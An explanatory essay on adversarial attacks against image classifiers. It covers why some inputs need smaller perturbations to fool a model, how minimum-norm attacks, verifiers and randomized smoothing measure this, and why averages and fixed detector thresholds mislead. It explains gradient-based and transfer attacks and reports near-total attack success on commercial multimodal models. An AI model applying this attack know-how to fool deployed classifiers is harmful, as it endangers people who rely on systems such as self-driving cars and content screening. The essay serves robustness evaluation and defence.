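# Why some inputs are easier to attack than others, and what average robustness figures and fixed detection thresholds miss

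## What does it mean to say that one image is easier to attack than another?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. It receives the picture as a sequence of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. From these numbers it computes a raw score for every category, called a logit, and picks the category with the highest score. The logit margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. A classifier can label two pictures correctly with a large margin on one and a tiny margin on the other.

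An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The idea is older than modern neural networks. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), points to attacks on spam filters in 2004, and to two groups that independently found an effective way to attack neural networks in 2013. Their method uses the model's gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and shifts the pixels in the direction that makes an error more likely. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image network, by shifting each number in a photograph by about the smallest amount that an ordinary image file can record.

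Attacks in this family still work. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) cites Zhao and colleagues (2026), who report success rates near 100% against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two commercial models from 2025 that read images and text.

One image is easier to attack than another if a smaller change is enough to make the model get it wrong. The same model may misclassify one photograph after a change that nobody could see, but classify another correctly until the damage is plainly visible. An attack success rate near 100% doesn't show this difference because it doesn't measure how large a change each image needed. How easy an image is to attack is also separate from how harmful the wrong answer is.

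### How to measure a change

An ordinary image file stores each number in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so the smallest possible step is 1/255, or about 0.004. They measure the size of a whole perturbation with a norm, a rule that turns thousands of small changes into one figure. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) lists two more, the count of changed numbers (L0) and the sum of the sizes of all the changes (L1).

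The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations counts as larger. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of tiny photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing one number by 0.5 gives a perturbation of size 0.5 under both L∞ and L2. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives a perturbation of size 0.031 under L∞ but about 1.74 under L2. The first change is about sixteen times as large as the second under L∞, but less than a third as large under L2. Any claim that one image is easier to attack than another therefore depends on a norm, even if the norm isn't stated.

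The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the conventional L∞ budgets as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The usual L2 budgets are 0.5 and 3.0, respectively.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when someone attacks them within the budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs, or of attempts, on which the attack works. The two add up to 100% only if they have the same denominator. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack and 540 afterwards. Its robust accuracy is 54%. If the attacker targets only the 900 images that the model had right, the attack success rate is 360 out of 900, or 40%, and not the 46% found by subtracting robust accuracy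 from 100%.

An attack can also miss a harmful change that exists within the budget, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, the best-known evaluation tool, therefore runs four attacks one after another on each image and counts the image as broken if any succeeds.

### From one image to a percentage

One image is easier to attack than another if its critical ε is smaller. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, define critical ε as the largest perturbation size within which no change to the image can cause an error. It depends on both the image and the model. Finding it for a real network is hard, and most methods only find lower and upper bounds.

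Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images whose critical ε is at least as large as the budget. No permitted change to such an image causes an error, so it counts as correct. Otherwise, a perfect attacker finds a permitted change that causes an error, and the image counts as wrong. Images that the model gets wrong before any attack fail at every budget. Bosman and colleagues leave these images out of their distributions, and some definitions of robust accuracy also leave them out, which is another reason to check denominators.

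Scionis and colleagues write the same relation with the smallest successful change in place of critical ε; in theory, the difference between the two sizes is vanishingly small. They then plot robust accuracy against the budget, from zero upward, to get the robustness–perturbation curve, on which a published robust accuracy is one point. The curve can only fall or stay level as the budget grows, and its drop between two budgets is the share of images whose critical ε lies between them.

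### A worked example

The simplest classifier has two categories and one score, f(x) = w·x + b. It multiplies each number in the image x by a fixed weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog".

Suppose an attacker can change each number in the image by at most ε. To lower a positive score as much as possible, the attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one, each by ε. The score then falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The answer flips once ε‖w‖₁ exceeds the score, so the image's critical ε, its L∞ distance to the decision boundary, is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this formula and the corresponding one for L2, |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of the weight vector.

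Suppose each image has 1,000 numbers and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, so that ‖w‖₁ = 10. An image with a score of 0.1 has a critical ε of 0.01, and one with a score of 1.0 has a critical ε of 0.10. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker move any score by up to 0.31. That is enough to lower the first score to −0.21, which changes the classification from cat to dog, but the second score falls only to 0.69, so that image is still classified as a cat. In whole steps of 1/255, the attacker needs 3 steps to change the first classification and 26 to change the second.

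The aimed change shifts the score so much mainly because of its direction. If the attacker moved every number up or down by 8/255 at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.01, roughly a thirtieth of the shift from the aimed change. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this holds for high-dimensional inputs in general, because many tiny changes aligned with the weights add up to a large change in the output, while random noise has very little effect for its size.

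Two more images, with scores of 0.2 and 0.4, are enough to give a crude curve.

| Score | Critical ε | Holds at 4/255? | Holds at 8/255? | Holds at 16/255? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | no | no | no |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | yes | no | no |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | yes | yes | no |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | yes | yes | yes |
| Robust accuracy | | 75% | 50% | 25% |

On a different model, the two sturdier images might each score just over 8/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 would still be 50%, but at 9/255 it would be zero. Bosman and colleagues object to single figures because two networks can tie at the chosen budget even though the surviving images could withstand much larger perturbations on one network and only slightly larger ones on the other.

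We can also work backwards from published error rates to the spread of critical ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the images with no attack and 99% at a budget of 0.25, under an attack that is exact for linear models. About 97% of the images therefore had a critical ε between 0 and 0.25, but we can't tell from these two error rates where in that range each image's critical ε fell.

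This toy example leaves out three complications. First, pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 1, so an image with many pixels already at the limit can be somewhat harder to attack than the formula implies, though never easier. Second, when there are more than two categories, the attacker aims for the closest rival. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the distance to each rival by dividing the gap in scores by the size of the difference in weights. The closest rival need not be the one with the second-highest score. A rival that trails by 0.2 with a weight difference of 10 is 0.02 away, while one that trails by 0.3 with a weight difference of 30 is only 0.01 away. Third, a neural network has no single w. Its steepness changes from image to image, so we can't tell from the score alone which image is easier to attack.

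### Detectors and their thresholds

An operator who cannot make a classifier robust can try to detect attacks instead. An attack detector gives each input a detector score and flags the input as attacked if the score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that it flags.

The linear classifier's scores can be used to detect attacks. With a budget of 8/255, no attack can move a score by more than 0.31, so an attack that pushes an image across the boundary must leave it within 0.31 of the boundary. A rule that flags every input with a score between −0.31 and 0.31 therefore catches every successful attack within the budget. It also flags the clean images that score 0.1 and 0.2, a false positive rate of 50% on the four images in the table, so its detection rate means little without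 its false positive rate. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to build detectors for neural networks, with L2 budgets, and these can also flag many clean images. On one standard CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.5, one of the detectors caught at least 99% of attacks while flagging 93.6% of clean images. Training the network on attacked images first reduced the false positive rate to 32.2%.

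Most developers set the threshold from clean data because they cannot know what future attacks will look like. The sparse-autoencoder detector mentioned above counts how many attack-linked internal features an image activates. Its developers ran it on 100 clean images and set the threshold at the 98th percentile of their scores, aiming for a false positive rate of 2%. The two or three highest-scoring clean images therefore determine the threshold for every later image.

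Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. According to *USAD* (2026), 1,000 queries would produce about 50 false alarms, but would include only 10 real attacks if 1% of the queries are adversarial, and one if 0.1% are. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which deals with medical scans, recommends choosing the threshold for each problem according to whether avoiding false alarms or catching attacks matters more. Definitions of the detection rate also vary. *KoALA* (2025) calculates its rate only on images that the detector judged clean before the attack, which excludes images that the detector flags with or without the attack.

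### Who relies on these numbers

Zhang and colleagues consider three kinds of operator. A self-driving car that rejects a camera frame can stop safely, a platform that screens uploads can send a flagged picture to a human reviewer, and a face-recognition gate can ask for a second proof of identity. In each case the threshold determines who is affected by its errors, such as a passenger whose car stops for no reason or platform users who are shown a violating image.

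The closest documented case from practice in NIST's survey is a commercial detector of phishing web pages, which sends inputs it cannot classify confidently to security analysts. Among 4,600 of these inputs, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without using gradients. NIST also considers detecting adversarial examples about as hard as building a robust model.

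Researchers compare defences on RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack at one budget for each dataset and norm. Buyers in Europe will soon see robustness figures too. Under the EU's AI Act, as it stands on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for a high-risk system must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. According to the Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must also have measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect adversarial examples. For stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, these duties start on 2 December 2027; the National Law Review reports that an amendment this July moved the date from August 2026. Neither article lays down how to measure robustness, and a single percentage is the obvious figure to report.

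Evaluators usually summarize a model's robustness with one average, most often robust accuracy at a fixed budget, and operators usually flag attacks with one threshold for every input. How much either practice misses depends on how widely critical ε varies between images and on whether an attack changes the detector score by the same amount on every image.

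## How is the vulnerability of a single input measured?

For the linear classifier in the worked example, one division gives the exact critical ε. Neural networks have no such formula, so researchers use attacks to find upper bounds and proofs to find lower bounds. If an attack fools the model with a change of size 0.03, the image's critical ε is at most 0.03. If someone proves that no change up to 0.02 causes an error, it is at least 0.02. Its exact value between those bounds remains unknown. A few other measures describe different properties of the image, such as how rare the successful changes are.

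### Finding the smallest change that works

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the model misclassify x + δ, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. It returns the size of that perturbation as a distance for each image. A fixed-budget attack only tries to cause an error within a set distance, such as 8/255, and the evaluator has to rerun it for any other budget. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that the distances from a single minimum-norm run are enough to calculate robust accuracy at every budget.

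The fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack tracks the logit margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative when the model is wrong. FMN starts from the unchanged image with a perturbation budget of zero. At each step, it adjusts the budget and then changes the image within that limit.

Until the model makes its first error, FMN sets the budget by treating the network as linear around the current image. It divides the margin by the size of the gradient (for L∞, the sum of the gradient's absolute values) and adds the result to the size of the perturbation so far. On the linear classifier, the first budget is therefore |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁. An image with a score of 1.0 gets 1.0 / 10 = 0.10, which is its exact distance to the decision boundary. In a neural network the gradient changes as the image changes, so FMN corrects the estimate at every step.

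After the first error, FMN cuts the budget by a small fraction whenever the current image fools the model and raises it by a small fraction otherwise. Suppose the model first errs at a budget of 0.0400 and the fraction is 5%. The next budget is 0.0380. If the model classifies that image correctly and the fraction has fallen to 4%, FMN tries 0.0395. If that succeeds, 0.0395 is the smallest successful budget so far, and with a fraction of 3% the next attempt is at 0.0383. Because the fraction keeps shrinking, the budget changes less at each step and settles near the decision boundary.

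At each step, FMN shifts the image in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, pulls the perturbation back if it exceeds the budget, and clips pixel values to between 0 and 1. Each step takes one forward pass, which runs the model, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Pintor and colleagues gave each attack they compared at least 1,000 forward passes per image.

The smallest perturbation an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, because the attack has found an adversarial example of that size. The estimate can be too large if the search settles on a perturbation that no slight adjustment improves, even though a smaller one exists in another direction. Two attacks can get stuck in different places on the same image, so evaluators run several and keep the smallest result for each image. That result is the closest to the true minimum, and adding another attack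 can't make it worse.

### How good are the attacks?

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, used this rule to grade the attacks themselves. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks, tested them on nine image models with a cap of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and recorded the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. These record distances give a robustness–perturbation curve for an imaginary best attack. The optimality score of a real attack compares the area under its own curve with the area under the best one:

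optimality = (B − area of the attack) / (B − area of the best attack)

Here B is the model's accuracy without an attack, multiplied by the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. A score of 100% means the attack matched the record on every image.

The score is an average over images, so an attack can score well and still be wrong about one of them. The four images in the earlier table have critical ε of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10. B is 0.10, and the area under the best curve is the mean distance, 0.0425. An attack that is exact on three images but returns 0.05 instead of 0.04 on the other has an area of 0.045. Its optimality is (0.10 − 0.045) / (0.10 − 0.0425), or about 96%, although it overstates that image's robustness by a quarter.

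On CIFAR-10, the highest scores were 97.6% for L∞, 92.9% for L2 and 93.2% for L1, so no single attack was best on every image. Scores also depended on the software: under L1, the APGD attack scored 90.9% with its original code but about 26% in another library. The library's version made five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. Measurements made with that version would have made all the images look harder to attack than they are.

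Scionis and colleagues turned the same idea into a practical tool in July 2026. Their pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and a new version of APGD that searches for the smallest distance directly. Most of these also run from five random starting points, and all of them can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Running everything on every image would take too much compute, so they began with an empty set and repeatedly added whichever attack, or extra time for an attack already in the set, raised the optimality score most per additional pass. Stopping at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image gave three ensembles, each extending the one before. They built the ensembles on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model.

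Scionis and colleagues compared the ensemble with AutoAttack, the standard tool. AutoAttack gives only a yes or no for each image at one budget, so they ran it at ten budgets and joined up the results to get a curve. With 12,000 passes, the ensemble's optimality was at least as high as AutoAttack's on all 13 unseen models under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L∞. At the conventional L2 budgets, an average of 1.5 percentage points fewer images withstood the ensemble than withstood AutoAttack. On one ImageNet model, 20.3% of images withstood AutoAttack and 15.5% withstood the ensemble, so AutoAttack had missed a successful change within the budget for nearly 5% of the test images. At the usual L∞ budgets, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, by 0.2 points on average, probably because attackers and defenders have worked on that setting the most.

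The ensemble's distances are still only upper bounds on the smallest change that would fool the model, and its optimality scores compare it only with other attacks in the pool. All of these attacks use gradients, so a defence that obscures the model's gradients can make an image seem harder to attack than it is.

### Proving that no smaller change works

Lower bounds come from verifiers, programs that analyze every permitted change at once. If a complete verifier finishes, it either proves that no change up to a given ε causes an error or finds one that does. An incomplete verifier is faster but may return no answer.

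Complete verification can take a lot of computation because many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a number on if it is positive and output zero otherwise. If we knew which of the two each unit does, the network would be linear and the check would be easy. But some units can do either, depending on which of the permitted changes is made to the input. A branch-and-bound verifier therefore splits the region of permitted changes into smaller ones and checks them separately. Twenty undecided units allow about a million combinations. The verifier can rule out many of them together, but according to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), the computation that complete methods need in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the network.

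A verifier checks one image at one ε per query, so finding the critical ε takes a search. Bosman and colleagues searched over 200 values, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. Ordinary binary search tests the middle value, discards half of the range and repeats, so one slow query holds up the whole search. Nobody knows in advance whether a query will take a second or an hour. Their variant, k-binary search, runs k queries in parallel.

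With k = 2, the first two queries might test 0.135 and 0.267. An adversarial example at 0.135 also counts at 0.267, and a proof that the image is safe at 0.267 also covers 0.135, so in either case the program drops the query that is still running. The remaining outcomes don't settle the other query, which continues while a new one starts inside the range that is left. The search ends with two neighbouring values, for example a proof at 0.003 and an adversarial example at 0.005. Bosman and colleagues then record 0.003, a lower bound that is at most one step too low.

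Each query had a one-hour limit. A query that times out doesn't show whether the image can be attacked at that perturbation size, so the search has to try other sizes. If the verifier proves safety at 0.003, runs out of time at 0.005 and 0.007, and finds an adversarial example at 0.009, the recorded value is 0.003, but the true value could be anywhere up to 0.009. In tests on 12 small networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28-pixel images, about 9% of all queries ran out of time or memory. Most of these failures were harmless because other queries supplied the answer. With k = 2, only 61 of 2,301 image–network pairs ended with a wider gap between the largest size proved safe and the smallest size at which an attack was found.

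Running queries in parallel saves time up to a point. The search took 2 hours 43 minutes per image on average with one query at a time, 1 hour 52 minutes with two, and 1 hour 14 minutes with eight, though eight used more than twice as much total processor time as two. With sixteen, the average rose again because the queries had to share the machine's memory. Every setting gave the same bounds. Even with two queries at a time, searching 100 images one after another would take nearly eight days, and these networks are tiny by current standards.

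On CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, Bosman and colleagues switched to a faster verifier that runs on graphics processors, but they still found that complete verification took too much computation to produce dependable results. Time-outs were also much more common on networks that had gone through adversarial training (training on attacked images), so the lower bounds are loosest for the networks built to resist attacks. This is probably because the verifier must check larger regions around images that are harder to attack, and more units can be either active or inactive in those regions.

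The yearly verification competition still compares tools by their speed and the size of network they can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which the organisers ran every tool on the same kind of hardware. Bosman and colleagues write that no current verifier is practical for networks with billions of parameters.

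### Voting on noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gets a robustness guarantee for large networks by changing the classifier. The new, smoothed classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, runs the original network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The guarantee depends on p_A, the probability that the network gives that answer on a noisy copy. When the answer is correct, p_A is how often the network is right under noise.

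As *RRISE* (2026) sets out, Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if p_A is above one half, no L2 change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33.

The formula follows from a limit on how much the vote can change when the image moves. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, every noisy copy moves by r too, and the old and new clouds of copies overlap heavily when r is small compared with σ. In the worst case, the winning share falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve to the left of z. The winning share reaches one half, the point at which another class could win, when r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

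Suppose the noise has σ = 0.5 and the network is right on 99% of the noisy copies of one image and 80% of the copies of another. The first image has a certified radius of 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16, and the second has a radius of 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an L2 radius of 1.16 also covers every change of up to 1.16 / √3,072 = 0.021 per number, or about 5/255, which is less than the usual L∞ budget of 8/255.

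p_A can't be computed exactly, so evaluators estimate it from samples and use a cautious lower limit. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that this usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes per image. *RRISE* reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes more than 1,500 hours of GPU time, or nearly two minutes per image. Using fewer samples gives smaller radii. By an approximation in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), the reduction in radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. For the first image above, at 99.9% confidence, the reduction is about 0.18 with 1,000 samples, 0.06 with 10,000 and 0.02 with 100,000.

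Sampling also limits the certified radius. If the network is right on all 100,000 copies, the lower bound on p_A is 0.99993 and the certified radius is 1.91. An image with a true radius of 3 would also get 1.91, so the method can't tell the most robust images apart.

The certified radius is a lower bound on the L2 critical ε of the smoothed classifier. The bound does not apply to the original network, which might change its answer on the same image after a much smaller perturbation. Unlike a verifier's proof, it holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

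### How many changes would work

A successful attack shows that a harmful perturbation of an image exists, but not whether such perturbations are common or nearly impossible to find. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image. Its robust accuracy under a perfect attack would still be 0%, the same as with no defence.

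Adversarial sparsity measures how much freedom an attacker needs to succeed. For L2, the attacker may use only perturbations of a fixed size, the budget, whose direction lies within some angle of a random direction. A binary search finds the smallest angle at which a gradient attack succeeds, and the image's sparsity is the average of this angle over 100 random directions. For L∞, the measure starts from a random pattern that raises or lowers every number in the image by the full budget. Sparsity is then how many of these numbers, taken in a random order, the attacker must control to turn the pattern into a successful attack. In both cases, a larger value means that successful perturbations are rarer.

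On CIFAR-10, an undefended network had an L2 sparsity of 0.18 radians, or about 10 degrees, at a budget of 0.5. Adversarially trained networks scored between 0.51 and 0.59 radians, or around 30 degrees. L∞ sparsity, the number of input values the attacker must control, was about 57 out of 3,072 for the undefended network and between 202 and 277 for the trained ones. If successful patterns are scattered evenly, L∞ sparsity rises by one each time their number halves, so the trained networks would have far fewer successful patterns.

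Sparsity is meaningful only for images that the attacker can break at the chosen budget, so a stronger network can have a lower average sparsity. One adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 47% and a sparsity of 277, while a stronger one had 66% and 202. Olivier and Raj suggest that the stronger network resisted attacks on the images with few dangerous perturbations, which left more vulnerable images in its average. Sparsity can also detect partial protection that robust accuracy misses. Compressing images as JPEG files before classification left robust accuracy at zero but raised L∞ sparsity from 57 to 81.

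Sparsity gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on critical ε. An image may have one successful change very close by and hardly any others, which gives it a tiny critical ε and a high sparsity at larger budgets. Estimating sparsity is computationally heavy, since 100 directions with ten halvings each and 20 attack steps per halving take 20,000 steps per image. The estimate tends to be too high because the restricted attack can miss a perturbation that exists. Sparsity also misleads when successful changes cluster. If every change that brightens one pixel succeeded, the attack would need no freedom for half of all random directions and a lot for the rest. The average would be moderate even though half of all changes work.

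An input's distance to the decision boundary also depends on the direction. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) samples random directions within the subspaces that contain adversarial examples and measures the distance to the boundary along each one. These distances get longer and vary more as the subspace gains dimensions, but a minimum-norm attack finds only the shortest one.

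Probabilistic robustness, a simpler relative of sparsity, is the chance that a random perturbation within the budget leaves the prediction correct. It suits a camera with a noisy sensor better than a camera under attack, and its value depends on the kind of noise the evaluator assumes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, search a set of noise distributions for the most damaging one and prove that the result always lies between ordinary probabilistic robustness and robustness to a perfect attacker. If the set includes every possible distribution, the result equals robustness to a perfect attacker, because the worst distribution puts all its probability on the best attack.

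### Attackability as one over the distance

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, defines an attackability score as the reciprocal of the minimum distance, with a tiny constant added to the distance to avoid dividing by zero. Images close to a decision boundary have high scores. The score contains the same information as the distance, but averaging scores gives a different result from averaging distances. The four images in the table have scores of 100, 50, 25 and 10, with a mean of about 46. That corresponds to a distance of about 0.022, roughly half the true mean distance of 0.0425, because the most fragile images have the highest scores and contribute most to the mean.

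An input's attackability score is one over its distance to the nearest adversarial example. An attack overstates this distance, which makes the score too low. A verifier's lower bound understates it, which makes the score too high. Calculating the score takes as much compute as finding the distance.

Sridhar measures distance in attributes rather than pixels. The models in the study first predict 312 readable attributes of a bird, such as the shape of its beak, and then choose among 15 species with a linear classifier on those attributes. The distance is how far the attributes would have to move to change the predicted species. Because the classifier is linear, a formula like DeepFool's gives this distance with very little computation. Converting it into a lower bound on the change in pixels also requires knowing how strongly the attributes can respond to the pixels.

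The undefended model's average score is 2.196 in the results table but about 3.8 in the text. Adding a training penalty on small distances lowers the score to 0.07 and accuracy from 72.2% to 70.2%. At stronger settings, distances pass 4,000, even though two sets of 312 attributes, each between 0 and 1, can be at most √312 (about 17.7) apart. The formula leaves out these limits, so distances that large only show that the classifier's weights have become very similar across species. Accuracy at those settings drops to around 60% or less.

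### Harm is a separate scale

Severity can also mean how much damage the wrong output does. Distance doesn't measure this, because the attacks above accept any error. The definition used by Scionis and colleagues requires only a misclassification, not a particular wrong class. Even when their attacks aim at a particular wrong class, they keep a different error if they find it first and it is closer.

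Suppose a perturbation of size 0.01 can make a car's classifier read a stop sign as "give way", and one of size 0.04 can make it read the sign as "speed limit 100". For a no-entry sign, the nearest rival class is "speed limit 100", at 0.02. The stop sign has the smaller critical ε, so by that measure it is more vulnerable. But if the car slows down for give-way signs anyway, the no-entry sign is more dangerous, because it takes half as large a perturbation to make the car read it as "speed limit 100" and drive on.

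Measuring the distance to a particular wrong class helps when some errors matter more than others. Sridhar defines a version of the attackability score for each target class, and gives the example of an attacker who makes a malignant skin lesion look benign. An evaluator could report the smallest change that causes that error and ignore confusions between two harmless conditions. The distance to a particular wrong class is never smaller than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

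Measurements on the network can't determine which errors matter or how much, so people have to decide that. Reading a malignant lesion as benign does little harm if a doctor examines every patient anyway, but a lot if the network's answer is used to decide who goes home.

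## How much do images differ under the same attack?

In 2021, researchers testing attacks on ImageNet usually took a random sample of correctly classified images, most often 1,000, and treated them as interchangeable. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues checked this assumption in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) by attacking every image that met their conditions and counting how often the attack worked on each.

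### Forty-two chances per image

They used seven models: five convolutional networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two vision transformers, ViT-B and the larger ViT-L. They kept only the 19,025 images that all seven classified correctly, about 38% of ImageNet's validation set. Because this leaves out images that are harder to classify, the full set probably varies more under attack than their results suggest.

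An attacker who can't see inside a model can compute a perturbation on a different model and try it on the target. The attack transfers if the perturbation also works there. Seven models give 7 × 6 = 42 pairs of a source and a different target, so each image can transfer up to 42 times under each attack. The three attacks were PGD, which takes many small gradient steps within a budget; MI-FGSM, which adds momentum from earlier steps; and CW, which looks for a small L2 change. PGD and MI-FGSM had an L∞ budget of 38/255, more than nine times the 4/255 that is now conventional for ImageNet.

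Out of 799,050 possible transfers per attack, MI-FGSM achieved 67%, PGD 22% and CW 14%. Averaged over the three attacks, an image transferred about 14 times out of 42, and a large share of images transferred between 10 and 20 times. But 585 images transferred fewer than 5 times, and 1,743 transferred more than 25 times.

Some of this spread could be luck. Each attack on a source model produces a series of closely related perturbations, and Ozbulak and colleagues tried them on all six other models, so one lucky run can add several transfers to an image's count. Comparing groups of images chosen before any attack avoids this problem. Ozbulak and colleagues ranked the images by how close the model's second most likely class came to its first, then compared the 10% with the clearest predictions (the "hardest" images) to the 10% with the least clear predictions (the "easiest").

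| Source → target | Attack | All images | Hardest tenth | Easiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B → ViT-L | CW | 14.6% | 3.8% | 44.2% |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | CW | 26.7% | 12.3% | 56.9% |
| ViT-L → AlexNet | CW | 12.5% | 0.0% | 62.4% |
| AlexNet → SqueezeNet | CW | 68.4% | 26.3% | 97.0% |
| ViT-L → AlexNet | MI-FGSM | 94.2% | 80.6% | 98.9% |

Between the two transformers, the CW attack transferred more than eleven times as often on the easiest tenth of images as on the hardest tenth in one direction, and nearly five times as often in the other. Each tenth contains about 1,900 images, so differences this large can't be chance.

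The gap in the last row is much smaller because MI-FGSM is strong enough to succeed on nearly every image. The images still differ in how large the successful perturbations were, with an average L∞ size of 0.03 on the easiest tenth and 0.10 on the hardest. Those averages leave out the images on which the attack failed, most of them in the hardest tenth, so the real gap is probably wider. If an evaluator picks a budget at which the attack succeeds on almost every image or almost none, the success rate will not show how much the images differ.

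Models misclassified many images even without an aimed attack. Ozbulak and colleagues added random noise to each image, or shifted all its pixel values by the same amount (they call this a change in contrast), changing no pixel by more than 38/255. For 9,615 of the 19,025 images, about half, at least one of these changes made at least one model err. Random noise is much weaker than an aimed change, so the images it flipped were probably very close to a decision boundary. The 50% figure is generous, though, because it counts an image if only one of seven models failed, some of them old and weak, and the noise was tried several times. The more useful result is that PGD attacks on these images also transferred far more often than attacks on the other half.

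### Ten thousand random samples

Ozbulak and colleagues then tested how much a published result could depend on the choice of images. They drew 1,000 of the 19,025 images at random, computed the transfer rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. For PGD from ViT-B to ViT-L, the rate averaged 44.7% but ranged from 38.7% to 51.2% across samples. The average size of the successful perturbations also varied between samples, by up to 1.01 in L2 and 0.03 (8/255) in L∞.

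Random sampling would produce nearly the same 12.5-point gap for any yes-or-no outcome with the same overall rate, so the gap is not further evidence that images differ. If 44.7% of all the images transfer, the share in a random 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the lowest and highest of 10,000 such shares will typically be almost 12 points apart. The calculation is the same whether the successes come from a fixed group of fragile images or from coin flips. Two research groups that each drew 1,000 images at random would usually get rates within about 4 points of each other.

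That is still enough to reverse the ranking of two attacks that differ by a point or two, if their developers tested them on different images. Choosing images non-randomly distorts the results much more. On the same pair of models, PGD transferred on 27.5% of the hardest tenth of images and 72.8% of the easiest tenth, so a researcher who happened to collect mostly clear, typical photographs could report less than half the success rate of one who collected ambiguous ones.

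The hard images also tend to stay hard when the attack changes. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) measured how much distortion each image needed before a transfer succeeded. If one attack needed a large distortion for a given image, source and target, other attacks probably did too, whether they were simple or elaborate. One source model usually did clearly better than the rest, but only on about 60% of the images, and a different source would have worked better on the other 40%.

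### How critical ε is spread

A transfer rate depends both on how close the image is to an error on the target model and on how well a perturbation made on one model carries over to another. Bosman and colleagues isolated the first factor by calculating verified lower bounds on critical ε for their 12 small MNIST networks, all trained in the ordinary way. They used the correctly classified images among the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images.

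On the test images, the mean critical ε was between 0.027 and 0.068, depending on the network. The most fragile image on each network had a critical ε between 0.001 and 0.011. Within each network, the mean was between 5 and 64 times the minimum. On one of the sturdier networks, 93% of the training images withstood a budget of 0.012 and 66% withstood 0.04, so more than a quarter of them had a critical ε between those two budgets.

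For 11 of the 12 networks, the values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, images differ from the typical one by similar factors rather than similar amounts, so low values bunch together near zero and high values spread out in a long tail.

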